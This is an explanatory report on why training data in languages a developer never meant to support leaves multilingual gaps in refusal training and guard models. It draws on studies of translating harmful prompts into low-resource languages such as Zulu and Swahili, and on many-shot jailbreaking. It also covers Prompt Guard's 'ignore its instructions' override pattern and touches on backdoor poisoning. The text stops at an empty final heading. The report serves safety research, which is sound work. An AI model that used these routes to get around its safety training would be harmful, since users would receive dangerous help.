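# Training data outside a model's intended scope as a jailbreak vulnerability in language models

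## How language models are trained and made to refuse

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of text. Their developers then train them to refuse requests for dangerous help. This refusal training can work in one language and fail in another. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT the same question about self-harm in four languages. The model declined to help in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

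ChatGPT had learned enough Thai and Swahili to understand and answer the question, but according to Deng and colleagues, work on safety had concentrated on English. Does training data in languages, formats and subjects that a developer never planned to support make a model easier to misuse? If so, should the developer remove the data, extend the safety training to cover it, or restrict what the model will respond to?

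The example is old, and plain translation works less well on newer models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested 47 harmful prompts on seven commercial models, in English and in machine translation into four African languages. Only one model, DeepSeek-V3, gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language. Understanding why translation ever worked, and why it might still work in some cases, requires knowing how developers build these models.

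### Pretraining

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next tokens more probable. Nobody labels passages as good or harmful. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and, to varying degrees, the human languages in the text.

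Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, which makes its Olmo 3 models a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining set of 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% of it comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Another 14% is academic PDFs, 7% is computer code, and most of the rest is mathematics. Two much shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and the other on long documents.

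The product at this point is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse. When Alibaba's Qwen team needed examples of unsafe answers, it found that its safety-trained models rarely produced any, so it had base models write them (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

### Instruction tuning and safety training

Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, a method known as supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Safety training can begin in the same stage, by mixing in harmful prompts whose "good answer" is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusals, gives the quantity that training minimizes. In simpler notation it is

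$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y)}\;\sum_{t}\;\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the target answer, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer given everything before it. The *N* examples come from two datasets, one of ordinary prompts with good answers and one of harmful prompts with refusals. The model learns to imitate refusals in the same way as any other answer, so its safety training depends entirely on which examples are in the second dataset. That dataset can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up roughly 5% of the training examples and the model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of Olmo 3, has nearly the same proportion, with 110,295 safety prompts out of 2,152,112.

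A model first learns to refuse by imitating example refusals. The next stage, preference optimization, trains it on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies then hire testers to attack the trained model, a practice called red-teaming, and use the failures the testers find for more training or for filters.

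Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Each example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. For a harmful prompt the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. Ettinger and colleagues train Olmo 3 to maximize the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{chosen}) - g(\text{rejected})\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{\text{length of } y}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(y)}{p_{\text{before}}(y)}$$

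*g* compares the model's current probability of giving an answer with its probability before this stage began. Training widens the gap in *g* between the chosen answer and the rejected one. Dividing by the answers' lengths stops long answers from dominating. β controls how far the model drifts from its starting point, and σ is a standard function that flattens out once the gap is large.

The answers in these pairs can come from people or from the model itself. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, used refusals that people wrote and refusals that the model generated when instructed to refuse. Its developers paired each human-written refusal with the model's own earlier answer, which served as the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, took its rejected answers only from the model being trained. Most harmful prompts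 yielded no pair because the model never complied with them after supervised training.

Safety accounts for 26,671 of the 259,922 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, and a final round of reinforcement learning follows. These later stages serve many purposes besides safety, and they do not reliably improve it. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 92.1 on the developers' safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after reinforcement learning.

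Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, the first on 45.4 billion tokens to teach step-by-step reasoning and the second on 3.4 billion. Safety prompts made up 4% of the first round and 5% of the second. If these examples were of average length, they would total about 2 billion tokens, or one for every 3,000 in pretraining. The true share is probably lower, since a refusal tends to be shorter than a worked solution in mathematics. The safety data is also narrower in content than the pretraining data. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for the failure that can result, in which a model's abilities extend to some kind of input but its safety training does not.

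### Guard models

In addition to the chatbot's own refusals, developers can use a guard model, a separate classifier that checks what users send to the chatbot, what the chatbot writes back, or both. The application can then block whatever the guard flags. Qwen3Guard, a typical recent example, consists of Qwen3 chat models fine-tuned on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses to classify text as safe, unsafe or controversial. One variant checks the response once it is complete, while another checks each token as the chatbot produces it and can stop an answer partway through.

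A guard's training data also has gaps. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but almost half of its training samples are in Chinese or English, and thirteen languages account for 94%. For most of the other languages, it presumably relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining. Some guards are designed for far fewer languages. *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on a moderation filter for Arabic, reports 8 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 17 for a research model called PolyGuard.

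Guards can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), on another multilingual guard, warns that a classifier that relies on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also turn away innocent users. Similarly, if foreign-language text appears in the training set mainly as a disguise for attacks, the guard may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of danger.

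Even the correct label can be a matter of policy. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On one English test set its largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. (The score, called F1, combines both kinds of mistake, and 100 is perfect.)

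### Jailbreaks, attack success and over-refusal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safety training taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a prompt the model would refuse and submits an altered version of it. Translating the prompt is one way to alter it. Deng and colleagues distinguish deliberate attackers from people who, without bad intent, ask in their own language and receive an answer that an English speaker would not get.

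Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with unsafe help, according to a specified judge. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. If the model gives unsafe help on 30 of the harmful prompts and refuses 24 of the harmless ones, its attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%, and its over-refusal rate is 24/200, or 12%. Anyone claiming that a model is safe should report both rates, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless.

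*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports results for a model tested in Hausa, a West African language. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut that to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. DPO did not improve the quality of the model's Hausa, because its objective depends on the gap between two answers and not on how fluent either one is.

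A model's poor command of a language can keep the attack success rate low even where safety training has had very little effect. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, sent GPT-4 520 harmful requests in English and in machine translation into twelve other languages. Human annotators recorded whether the model engaged with each request, refused it, or gave an unclear response. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests in English (five prompts) and 53.08% in Zulu. In Hmong it engaged with only 28.85%, but it refused just 4.62%. The other two thirds of its Hmong responses were unclear, often because it identified or translated the text without acting on it.

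The study's best-known number, 79%, is the share of requests that got through in at least one of four low-resource languages, as if an attacker had tried all four.

Studies also differ in how they judge responses, so percentages from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Yong and colleagues counted any engagement with the topic of the request. Deng and colleagues looked for unsafe content, and for most of their work they used GPT-4 to judge responses translated into English with Google Translate. They had first compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human annotators and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

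### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Researchers often estimate how much text a language has by its share of Common Crawl, because so much pretraining text comes from there. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. The table uses these thresholds to classify languages, with shares taken from Marx and Dunaiski and from *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark.

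| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Level | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.15% | High | *M-GATE* |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | High | *M-GATE* |
| Korean | 0.84% | Medium | *M-GATE* |
| Arabic | 0.65% | Medium | *M-GATE* |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | Low | Marx and Dunaiski |
| Swahili | 0.0095% | Low | Marx and Dunaiski |
| Zulu | 0.0011% | Low | Marx and Dunaiski |
| Xhosa | 0.0007% | Low | Marx and Dunaiski |

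Low-resource languages vary widely in their share of the data. Xhosa's share is 0.0007%, and Afrikaans has more than thirteen times as much. A low-resource language can also have many speakers. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and put its native speakers at 285 million. Speakers may also write online in another language. *M-GATE* attributes Tagalog's share of only 0.010% to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Common Crawl acknowledges that its collection has always leaned towards English.

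Papers differ in how they classify languages as high-, medium- or low-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same percentage limits as Deng and colleagues and classifies Bengali as medium-resource. Yong and colleagues use an older classification and count Arabic as high-resource. *M-GATE* places Korean and Arabic in its top tier and Czech and Indonesian below them, on the grounds that the leading AI companies invest more in the first two. *BYOL* (2026), which covers adding languages to existing models, uses word counts from a cleaned-up web collection instead of percentages and defines low-resource as 5 million to 2 billion words. When a study reports a result for "low-resource languages", the names of the languages are therefore more informative than the label.

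### How this differs from data poisoning

Attackers can also use training data to make a model unsafe on purpose. In data poisoning, they plant text where a developer is likely to collect it, in order to change how the finished model behaves. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model acts normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker intended.

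Off-scope data is training data in a language, format or subject outside what the developer says the model is for. People usually don't write it to attack a model. For example, a web crawler might copy a Swahili news page written for Swahili readers. Anyone who then writes to the model in Swahili uses what it learned from that page, without needing a secret trigger. A developer who searches for poisoned documents looks for signs of tampering, and the news page has none.

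## What a model's intended scope is

Whether the Swahili news page is off-scope data depends on what the developer says the model is for. Developers usually state this in a model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its training, uses and limits. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, the card for a model released in April 2025, lists 12 supported languages. Six are European (English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese and Italian), and the others are Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Tagalog. Meta pretrained the model on 200 languages but classes use in any unsupported language as out of scope. Swahili is not among the 12, so the news page would be off-scope data for Llama 4.

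### Intended, training and safety scope

The intended scope, *I*, is the set of languages, subjects and uses that a developer says a model is for. The training scope, *T*, is the set of languages, formats and subjects that the training data in fact contains. The safety scope, *S*, is the part of the possible inputs that safety training, guard models and safety tests cover. Writing "∖" for "but not in", the two differences that matter are

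$$T \setminus I \;\;\text{(off-scope data)} \qquad\qquad T \setminus S \;\;\text{(the vulnerability)}$$

Mismatched generalization can occur anywhere in *T* ∖ *S*, which is defined without reference to the model's intended scope. For example, if a developer declares that a model is for English only, its ability in Zulu does not change.

The languages outside a model's intended scope can differ from those its safety work leaves vulnerable. Llama 4 was trained on 200 languages and supports 12, so 188 are off-scope. If the safety work covered exactly those 12, the same 188 would be vulnerable. If it covered 50, 150 would be vulnerable. If it covered only English, 199 would be vulnerable, including 11 that Meta supports.

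The intended scope still matters because developers usually use it to decide what to train and test for safety. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, covers Llama 3.1, which supports eight languages. In a footnote, Meta states that it has not optimized or "safety tuned" the model for the other languages in its training data. The paper gives multilingual safety results for the supported languages. Meta built *S* to match *I*, so the off-scope languages were mostly the same as the vulnerable ones.

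The model might fail on an input in *T* ∖ *S*, but it may well not. Refusals learned in one language, for example, sometimes carry over to another. Meta's researchers found that safety training in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages, though some benefited more than others. They also warned that the variety of Llama 3's training data might lead it to generate harmful content, particularly in languages other than English.

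The training scope is also only an approximation of what a model can handle, since a model can sometimes work with a language that was not in its training data. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report from Meta on a model that runs on home computers, gives results on Linguini, a test in which the model has to work out the rules of an obscure language from a few translated examples. Muse Glimmer fully solved 8.8% of the problems, and two rival models of similar size solved 3.8% and 2.5%. With scores this low, a language missing from the training data is of little use to an attacker, and *T* remains a reasonable guide to what the model can handle.

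### What Meta has declared since 2024

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024. According to a footnote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it pretrained them on multilingual data but intended them for use in English. Three months later it released Llama 3.1, which supports eight languages. *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta's model card for the smallest version, says that training covered more languages than those eight and puts the rest out of scope. Multilingual text made up 8% of the data mix. For the largest version, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, that is roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, although some were in supported languages such as Spanish and Hindi.

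Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, released in August 2026, has an out-of-scope clause that covers unlawful use, breaches of the licence and audio, but does not mention languages. The warning about languages has moved to a list of limitations, where Meta says that it has not evaluated the model on every language in the pretraining data, and that performance may be worse outside a "strongly supported set". Meta says developers should run their own safety tests in the languages they plan to use.

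| Model | Released | Languages supported | Languages in pretraining | Meta's position on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | English | Several | Not intended for use |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8 | More than 8 | Out of scope |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 12 | 200 | Out of scope |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | About 140 | More than 100 | Not all evaluated; developers should test |

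The intended scope has grown much faster than the public evidence about the safety scope. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes seven multilingual benchmarks, which measure translation, reading comprehension, reasoning and tool use. None measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The paper's section on trust describes safety training in some detail but does not name the languages used, so Meta may have trained refusals in many of the 140 languages or in very few.

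Outsiders know little about the training scope either. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its *Meta Transparency Report*, which draws on the Llama 4 card, gave Meta zero for disclosing the mix of languages in its training data and zero for the mix of domains, such as news, code and social media. Even a full score on languages requires a company to list only those that make up at least 1% of the data, so Swahili, with its tiny share of Common Crawl, would almost certainly be missing from the list.

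### What an out-of-scope clause does

The clause identifies uses that Meta has not prepared the model for and makes developers who build on the model responsible if they go ahead with them. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that developers may fine-tune Llama for further languages, provided they follow the licence and the acceptable use policy. The Llama 4 card makes them responsible for ensuring that any use in those languages is safe. Under the licence, Meta supplies the model "as is", and whoever uses it must judge whether the use is appropriate and bear the risk.

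The clause is closer to a warning than a ban. Neither the Llama 3.1 licence nor the acceptable use policy that forms part of it contains a rule about languages. The policy prohibits such things as fraud, weapons development and malicious code. Someone who chats with Llama 3.1 in Swahili is using it outside its declared scope but does not appear to be breaking its terms. A copy of the Llama 3.1 card in NVIDIA's software catalogue warns that the model may produce text in languages that fall short of Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness, and strongly discourages developers from using it for conversations in those languages without added controls.

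None of this changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Everyone who downloads Llama 4 gets whatever it learned from all 200 languages. Meta's sample instructions for developers list the 12 supported languages but then direct the model to respond in whatever language the user writes in.

There is still a good case for the clause. A developer can't test everything, and it is better to say so than to let people assume that a model is equally safe in every language it can write. Testing is expensive. Meta used more than 4,000 prompts per language or capability in its internal safety benchmarks for Llama 3, and native speakers wrote many of the foreign-language ones. At that rate, eight languages need more than 32,000 prompts and 200 would need more than 800,000, not counting training examples. The clause also lets people who know a language well adapt the model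 to it, which would be harder if Meta had removed the language from the training data.

One objection to the clause is that an attacker has no reason to comply with it. Meta would not know about a violation, because it says it cannot see what people type into copies of Llama that they or other companies run. The people most likely to use the model outside its intended scope by accident don't see the clause either. Someone who writes in Bengali to a shopping app has probably never heard of the model behind it, let alone read its model card.

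The clause also addresses too few developers. It is written for those who plan to use Llama in an additional language, and they already have every reason to think about safety in that language. A company that builds an English-only service might conclude that the clause doesn't apply to it, even though its users can type in any language. The Llama 4 card does advise all developers to add guard models and test their own applications, but an English-speaking team could follow that advice and test only in English. The clause can help a careful developer, but it doesn't stop an attacker, so it can't substitute for safety work in the languages the model has learned.

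### Hard cases

Some assistants have no stated limits. If a developer says that a model is for any lawful purpose in any language, *I* includes everything, and no training data is off-scope. The vulnerability remains, because the model may still have learned Zulu from the web and refusals mostly from English, just as it would have if the developer had called Zulu unsupported. Muse Glimmer, with 140 languages and a short list of exclusions, comes close to this case. The claim that off-scope data causes jailbreaks doesn't apply to models with no off-scope data, so the useful comparison for them is between *T* and *S*.

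A developer can also support a language without giving it full safety coverage. Meta says it tested Llama 4 with Llama Guard 3, a guard model that supports eight languages. Llama 4 also supports Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese, which the guard does not. Llama 4's own refusals may work well in those four languages, but the guard's coverage has a gap inside the model's intended scope. Coverage is uneven even among the guard's eight languages. When Meta's researchers used it to filter both the prompts and the responses of the largest Llama 3.1 model, violations of the safety policy fell by 86% in English, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. A list of supported languages therefore shows where a developer intended the model to work, but gives little information about how well its safeguards work there.

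Formats cause a similar problem. Meta tested Llama 4's image understanding with up to five images at a time and left it to developers to test and tune the model for more. A question about an ordinary subject with eight photographs attached is therefore in scope by subject but out of scope by format. Combinations are easier to overlook. A safety scope can include Thai text and English questions about images but not Thai questions about images. Meta's FAQ, for example, lists the 12 supported languages for applications that take in text and produce text, so the list doesn't cover a Thai question about a photograph, even though the model supports both Thai and images. Muse Glimmer's testing has the same gap, since Meta's multilingual evaluation used only text.

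A format may need its own safety data even when the developer supports it. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which is long enough for many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker includes many examples of an assistant giving unsafe answers before making the real request. Meta's researchers considered long-context models vulnerable to this attack without specific countermeasures, so they added training examples in which the model behaves safely despite such demonstrations. Without those examples, the model would have supported long prompts that were outside its safety scope.

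### Jailbreaks and out-of-scope responses

Meta's clause on out-of-scope use of Llama 4 covers both unsupported languages and prohibited uses, so it applies to a request for a bread recipe in Swahili as well as a request in English for malicious code. If the model gives the recipe, that is an out-of-scope response, meaning an answer outside the model's purpose, whether or not it is harmful. It isn't a jailbreak, because the model wasn't trained to refuse bread recipes. If the user disguises the request for malicious code and the model complies, that is a jailbreak, because safety training taught the model to refuse such requests.

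An answer can be in an unsupported language and also give a kind of help that the model learned to refuse. This happens when a user translates a request for malicious code into Swahili and the model complies. Although the safety training contained no Swahili, the model learned to refuse this kind of help, since it refuses the same request in English. But if the safety training never covered some type of harm in any language, the model has no refusal to get around, and a harmful answer shows a gap in the developer's policy that training on more languages would not fix.

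Someone other than the original developer may set the intended scope. A bank that builds a customer service assistant on Llama 4 might want it to discuss only accounts. If a customer persuades it to write a poem in English, the answer is outside the bank's intended scope but well within Meta's. The bank may have to pay for computing time it didn't want to provide, but nobody has received dangerous help. Almost all the training data is outside the bank's scope, including large amounts of English text that Meta's safety training covers well. This is another reason not to treat off-scope data as unsafe in itself.

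Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that looks for attacks in prompts, uses a different definition. It treats any technique that explicitly tries to override a model's safety conditioning or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a direct jailbreak. By that definition, the customer who gets the bank's assistant to write a poem by telling it to ignore its instructions has attempted a jailbreak, but a person who asks a dangerous question in plain Zulu, with no other trick, arguably has not. The definition suits a filter that searches for suspicious wording, but it is a poor fit for measuring harm from gaps between languages, because it can count the poem and miss the dangerous answer.

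The difference also affects which remedy makes sense. A bank that doesn't want its model to write poems needs a way to keep the model on its purpose, and blocking every language but English might be part of that. In a general assistant, the same block would stop some jailbreaks, but it would also prevent a Swahili speaker from getting the bread recipe.

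## How unplanned languages and domains enter the training data

Meta knew that it was training Llama 4 on 200 languages. Other developers try to build an English model but still train it on some non-English text, because their filters miss some of it. The share is usually below 1%, but 1% of a web crawl can be tens of billions of tokens. Whether this text matters for safety depends first on whether the model learns anything useful from it.

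### How a language filter works

A web crawl consists of billions of documents without reliable language labels, so the developer runs each one through a classifier, a small program trained on examples to recognize languages. A common choice is fastText, which uses words and short runs of letters to assign a probability to each language it covers. The developer keeps every document whose probability of being English is above a chosen threshold. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a version of fastText that covers 176 languages, with a threshold of 0.65.

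A filter of this kind keeps or discards whole documents, so any foreign text on an English page stays in the data if the page is kept. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined 100 passages from the training data of PaLM, an older Google model, that a classifier had flagged as mixing English and French. In 24 of them, unrelated English and French text appeared on the same web page. Another 21 cited names or references in the original language, and 10 came from people switching between languages in conversation. Another 40 contained translations or other text with related meanings in both languages, and the last 5 were errors.

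The classifier also mislabels some whole documents. A short passage gives it little text to work with. It may label a page in Nigerian Pidgin as English, because Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English. Computer code and encoded strings are not in any human language, but the classifier still has to give them a language label.

Small error rates leave a lot of text behind. Here is an invented example. A developer starts with a crawl of 10 trillion tokens, half of it non-English, and the filter wrongly keeps 0.5% of the non-English half:

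$$10\ \text{trillion} \times 0.5 \times 0.005 = 25\ \text{billion tokens}$$

The filter has removed 99.5% of the foreign text, leaving 25 billion tokens. Very little of this is in rare languages. If Swahili made up 0.0095% of the crawl, as it does of Common Crawl, and the filter also missed 0.5% of it, the training data would contain about 4.75 million tokens of Swahili.

### Foreign text in "English" training data

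Researchers once described models such as BERT and RoBERTa as trained only on English, and were surprised by how well the models handled other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) looked for non-English text in English pretraining data. They ran the fastText language classifier on every line of five English collections and on the first 50 million documents of a sixth, C4, and counted a line as non-English if it scored above 0.6 for another language. They then read 200 flagged lines from each collection to estimate how often the classifier was wrong.

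| Collection | Size | Estimated non-English tokens | Flagged lines with no foreign text (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 4.2 GB | 322,000 | 28 |
| English Wikipedia | 11.8 GB | 983,000 | 25 |
| Stories | 31 GB | 682,000 | 77 |
| OpenWebText | 38 GB | 18.6 million | 18 |
| CC-News | 76 GB | 201 million | 6 |
| C4 | 305 GB | 406 million (projected) | 4 |

RoBERTa's training data, which combines the first five collections, was 0.78% non-English. C4, the training data for the T5 model, was 0.22% non-English even after filtering for English.

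The errors in the last column were mostly misclassified English lines, often short or in non-standard English, such as dialogue in dialect. A stricter filter would therefore remove some English too. For the three largest collections, 572 of the 600 flagged lines contained foreign text. The check could not find foreign text that the classifier had labelled as English, so the true totals may be higher.

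The mix of languages can be arbitrary. The most common non-English language in RoBERTa's training data was Albanian, with 42.5 million tokens. Nearly all of these came from CC-News, a collection of news articles, while OpenWebText contained only about 8,800. RoBERTa's developers probably did not plan to train it on more Albanian than Spanish or French.

### Does the model learn from it?

Blevins and Zettlemoyer compared BERT, RoBERTa and T5 in about fifty languages with two models deliberately trained on many languages. One test measured how well each model predicted hidden words in Wikipedia articles, in bits per character (lower is better). On average, BERT scored 2.51 bits worse than the multilingual models and RoBERTa 0.87 bits worse. RoBERTa's training data contained 222 million non-English tokens, compared with 1.3 million in BERT's.

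The other tests used part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researchers first left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict the labels from its internal states. RoBERTa averaged 12.5 percentage points below the better multilingual model, XLM-R, but T5 beat one of the multilingual models in German and Portuguese. When the researchers trained the whole model on the task, RoBERTa's average gap with XLM-R shrank to 2.65 points.

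The models also tended to perform better in languages with more training text. For the larger version of RoBERTa, the rank correlation between the number of tokens in a language and tagging accuracy was 0.67, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. A language's similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. For T5, the correlation between token count and accuracy was only 0.13, partly because its vocabulary lacked many non-Latin characters. T5 replaced more than 40% of the tokens in Arabic, Greek, Hebrew and Hindi with a placeholder, so it could learn little from them. Once the researchers controlled for script, the correlation rose to 0.31.

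Tagging is a modest skill, and the averages don't show failures in individual languages. In German, of which RoBERTa had seen 37.8 million tokens, the larger version tagged 93.1% of words correctly, compared with 82.0% for a simple baseline that gives each word its most common tag. In Arabic, of which it had seen about 250,000 tokens, RoBERTa got 79.2% and the baseline 90.1%. RoBERTa learned something substantial from the leaked German, but there is little sign that it did from the leaked Arabic.

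The study also can't prove that the leaked text caused the ability. Languages with more leaked text may be easier for other reasons, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on purely English text. They suggested doing so but thought such text would be almost impossible to obtain at scale.

Briakou and colleagues came closer to a causal test, although they studied translations instead of whole languages. Google had deliberately trained PaLM on many languages, but nobody had set out to include translation exercises. The researchers found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering English and 44 other languages, in 0.34% of the training passages. They then trained small versions of PaLM with and without the pairs they had detected. Without the pairs, a model with 1 billion parameters scored an average of 7.4 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point scale, when translating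 from high-resource languages into English. With 8 billion parameters, the loss was about 2 to 3 points in several of the tests. The smaller model had learned an unplanned skill from a tiny fraction of the data, and the larger one could learn much of that skill without explicit examples.

English text also leaks into the training data of models meant for other languages. *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023) found that a classifier labelled around 3% of the documents in a Norwegian training set and 1% of those in a Danish one as English.

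### Olmo 3, a recent English-focused model

To build the web data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long documents, documents with too few letters, and repetitive text. They then applied the English filter, which they describe as keeping documents that "contain English text", a looser standard than keeping documents written only in English.

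The English filter removed 6.2 billion documents, about 11% of those that reached it. This was only 2.44% of the original pool because earlier steps had already removed nearly 80%, presumably including many non-English pages. Neither percentage measures how much non-English text passed the filter.

The developers checked the other sources in different ways. They used a different language detector for academic PDFs with machine-readable text, and a later cleaning step removed non-English documents that the detector had missed. They took only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. They selected code for its educational value and sorted it by programming language, but neither step is designed to catch comments in languages such as Russian or Chinese.

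Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of foreign-language text if such text made up 0.22% of its 4.51 trillion web tokens, as it did of C4. The real figure could be lower, because the developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of web pages in each subject, using a quality classifier that may well score foreign-language pages poorly. It could also be higher, because they repeated the best pages up to seven times, along with any foreign-language text on them. The developers may also have included some of this text deliberately, since their paper cites Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions and answers.

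The resulting models can do a good deal in other languages. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated and adapted school mathematics problems into 14 languages and checked them with native speakers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. The "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering, as did Qwen3-32B, a multilingual model, in this test.

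| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 91.8 | 49.0 | 10.6 (Marathi) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 95.5 | 72.0 | 29.4 (Estonian) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 96.4 | 73.2 | 19.3 (Estonian) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 96.8 | 86.2 | 69.7 (Marathi) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 | 92.8 | 89.5 (Icelandic) |

The larger Think model solved more than two thirds of the problems even in its worst language. Math is a somewhat easy test of language ability, because the digits are easy to recognize in any language and the answer is a number. Still, a model can't reliably solve word problems without understanding most of the words.

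It does this despite a vocabulary that suits English far better than other languages. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (Soegeng, Qorib et al., 2026) reports that Olmo 3 needs an average of 5.79 times as many tokens for translations of the same sentences in ten other languages as it does in English. In a Burmese example from an earlier Olmo model with the same vocabulary, the text takes 12 times as many. Token counts therefore exaggerate how much content in such languages a model was trained on. At the average rate, the 25 billion foreign tokens in the invented example would hold about as much content as 4.3 billion tokens of English.

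### How ability transfers between languages

These scores probably come from cross-lingual transfer as well as leaked text. In cross-lingual transfer, training in one language improves ability in another. A model that has learned from English how discounts work can solve a discount problem in Danish without having seen one before, as long as it knows enough Danish to recognize that "rabat" means discount.

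Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, offer a reason why it works. They took small models that other researchers had trained separately, each on a single language, and gave them translations of the same sentences. The models' internal states had similar structure. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models averaged 0.78 when the sentences matched and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled them. The result held for English and Swahili, with scores in the models' middle layers of 0.82 for matched sentences and 0.24 for shuffled ones.

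The researchers then tested whether one model could use another's internal states. They took an English model's state as it completed a sentence about a capital city, rotated it mathematically to fit a German model, and inserted it into that model. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. English text in the non-English training data is an unlikely explanation, since it made up at most 0.1% of that data in the main analysis. Learning to predict text seems to produce similar internal structure in different languages, so a model trained on two languages has less to learn about the second.

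Each of those models was trained on up to a gigabyte of text in its own language, much more than a filter would leave for most rare languages. Transfer may start with far less. *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023) tested for structural priming, in which a sentence in one language makes a similarly built sentence in another more likely. The effect appeared after fewer than a million tokens of the second language. But the languages were Dutch and English, which are closely related, and learning a sentence pattern is much easier than learning to answer a question.

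Transfer is also uneven across languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues analysed 46 models to find what predicts success in a language. Among the linguistic factors, the number of Common Crawl pages in the language mattered most, and grammatical distance from English also had an effect. Misreading the question explained only part of the models' difficulty. In languages with less text, they were somewhat worse at picking out the right numbers, worse still at the intermediate steps, and worst at the final answer.

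Model size had a larger effect than either linguistic factor. Doubling a model's parameters helped about as much as having 16 times as much text available in a language. Larger models also had smaller gaps between high- and low-resource languages, but size did not reduce the penalty for grammatical distance. A developer who trains a larger model with the same filter should therefore expect it to be more capable in languages they never planned to support.

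### Formats and subjects

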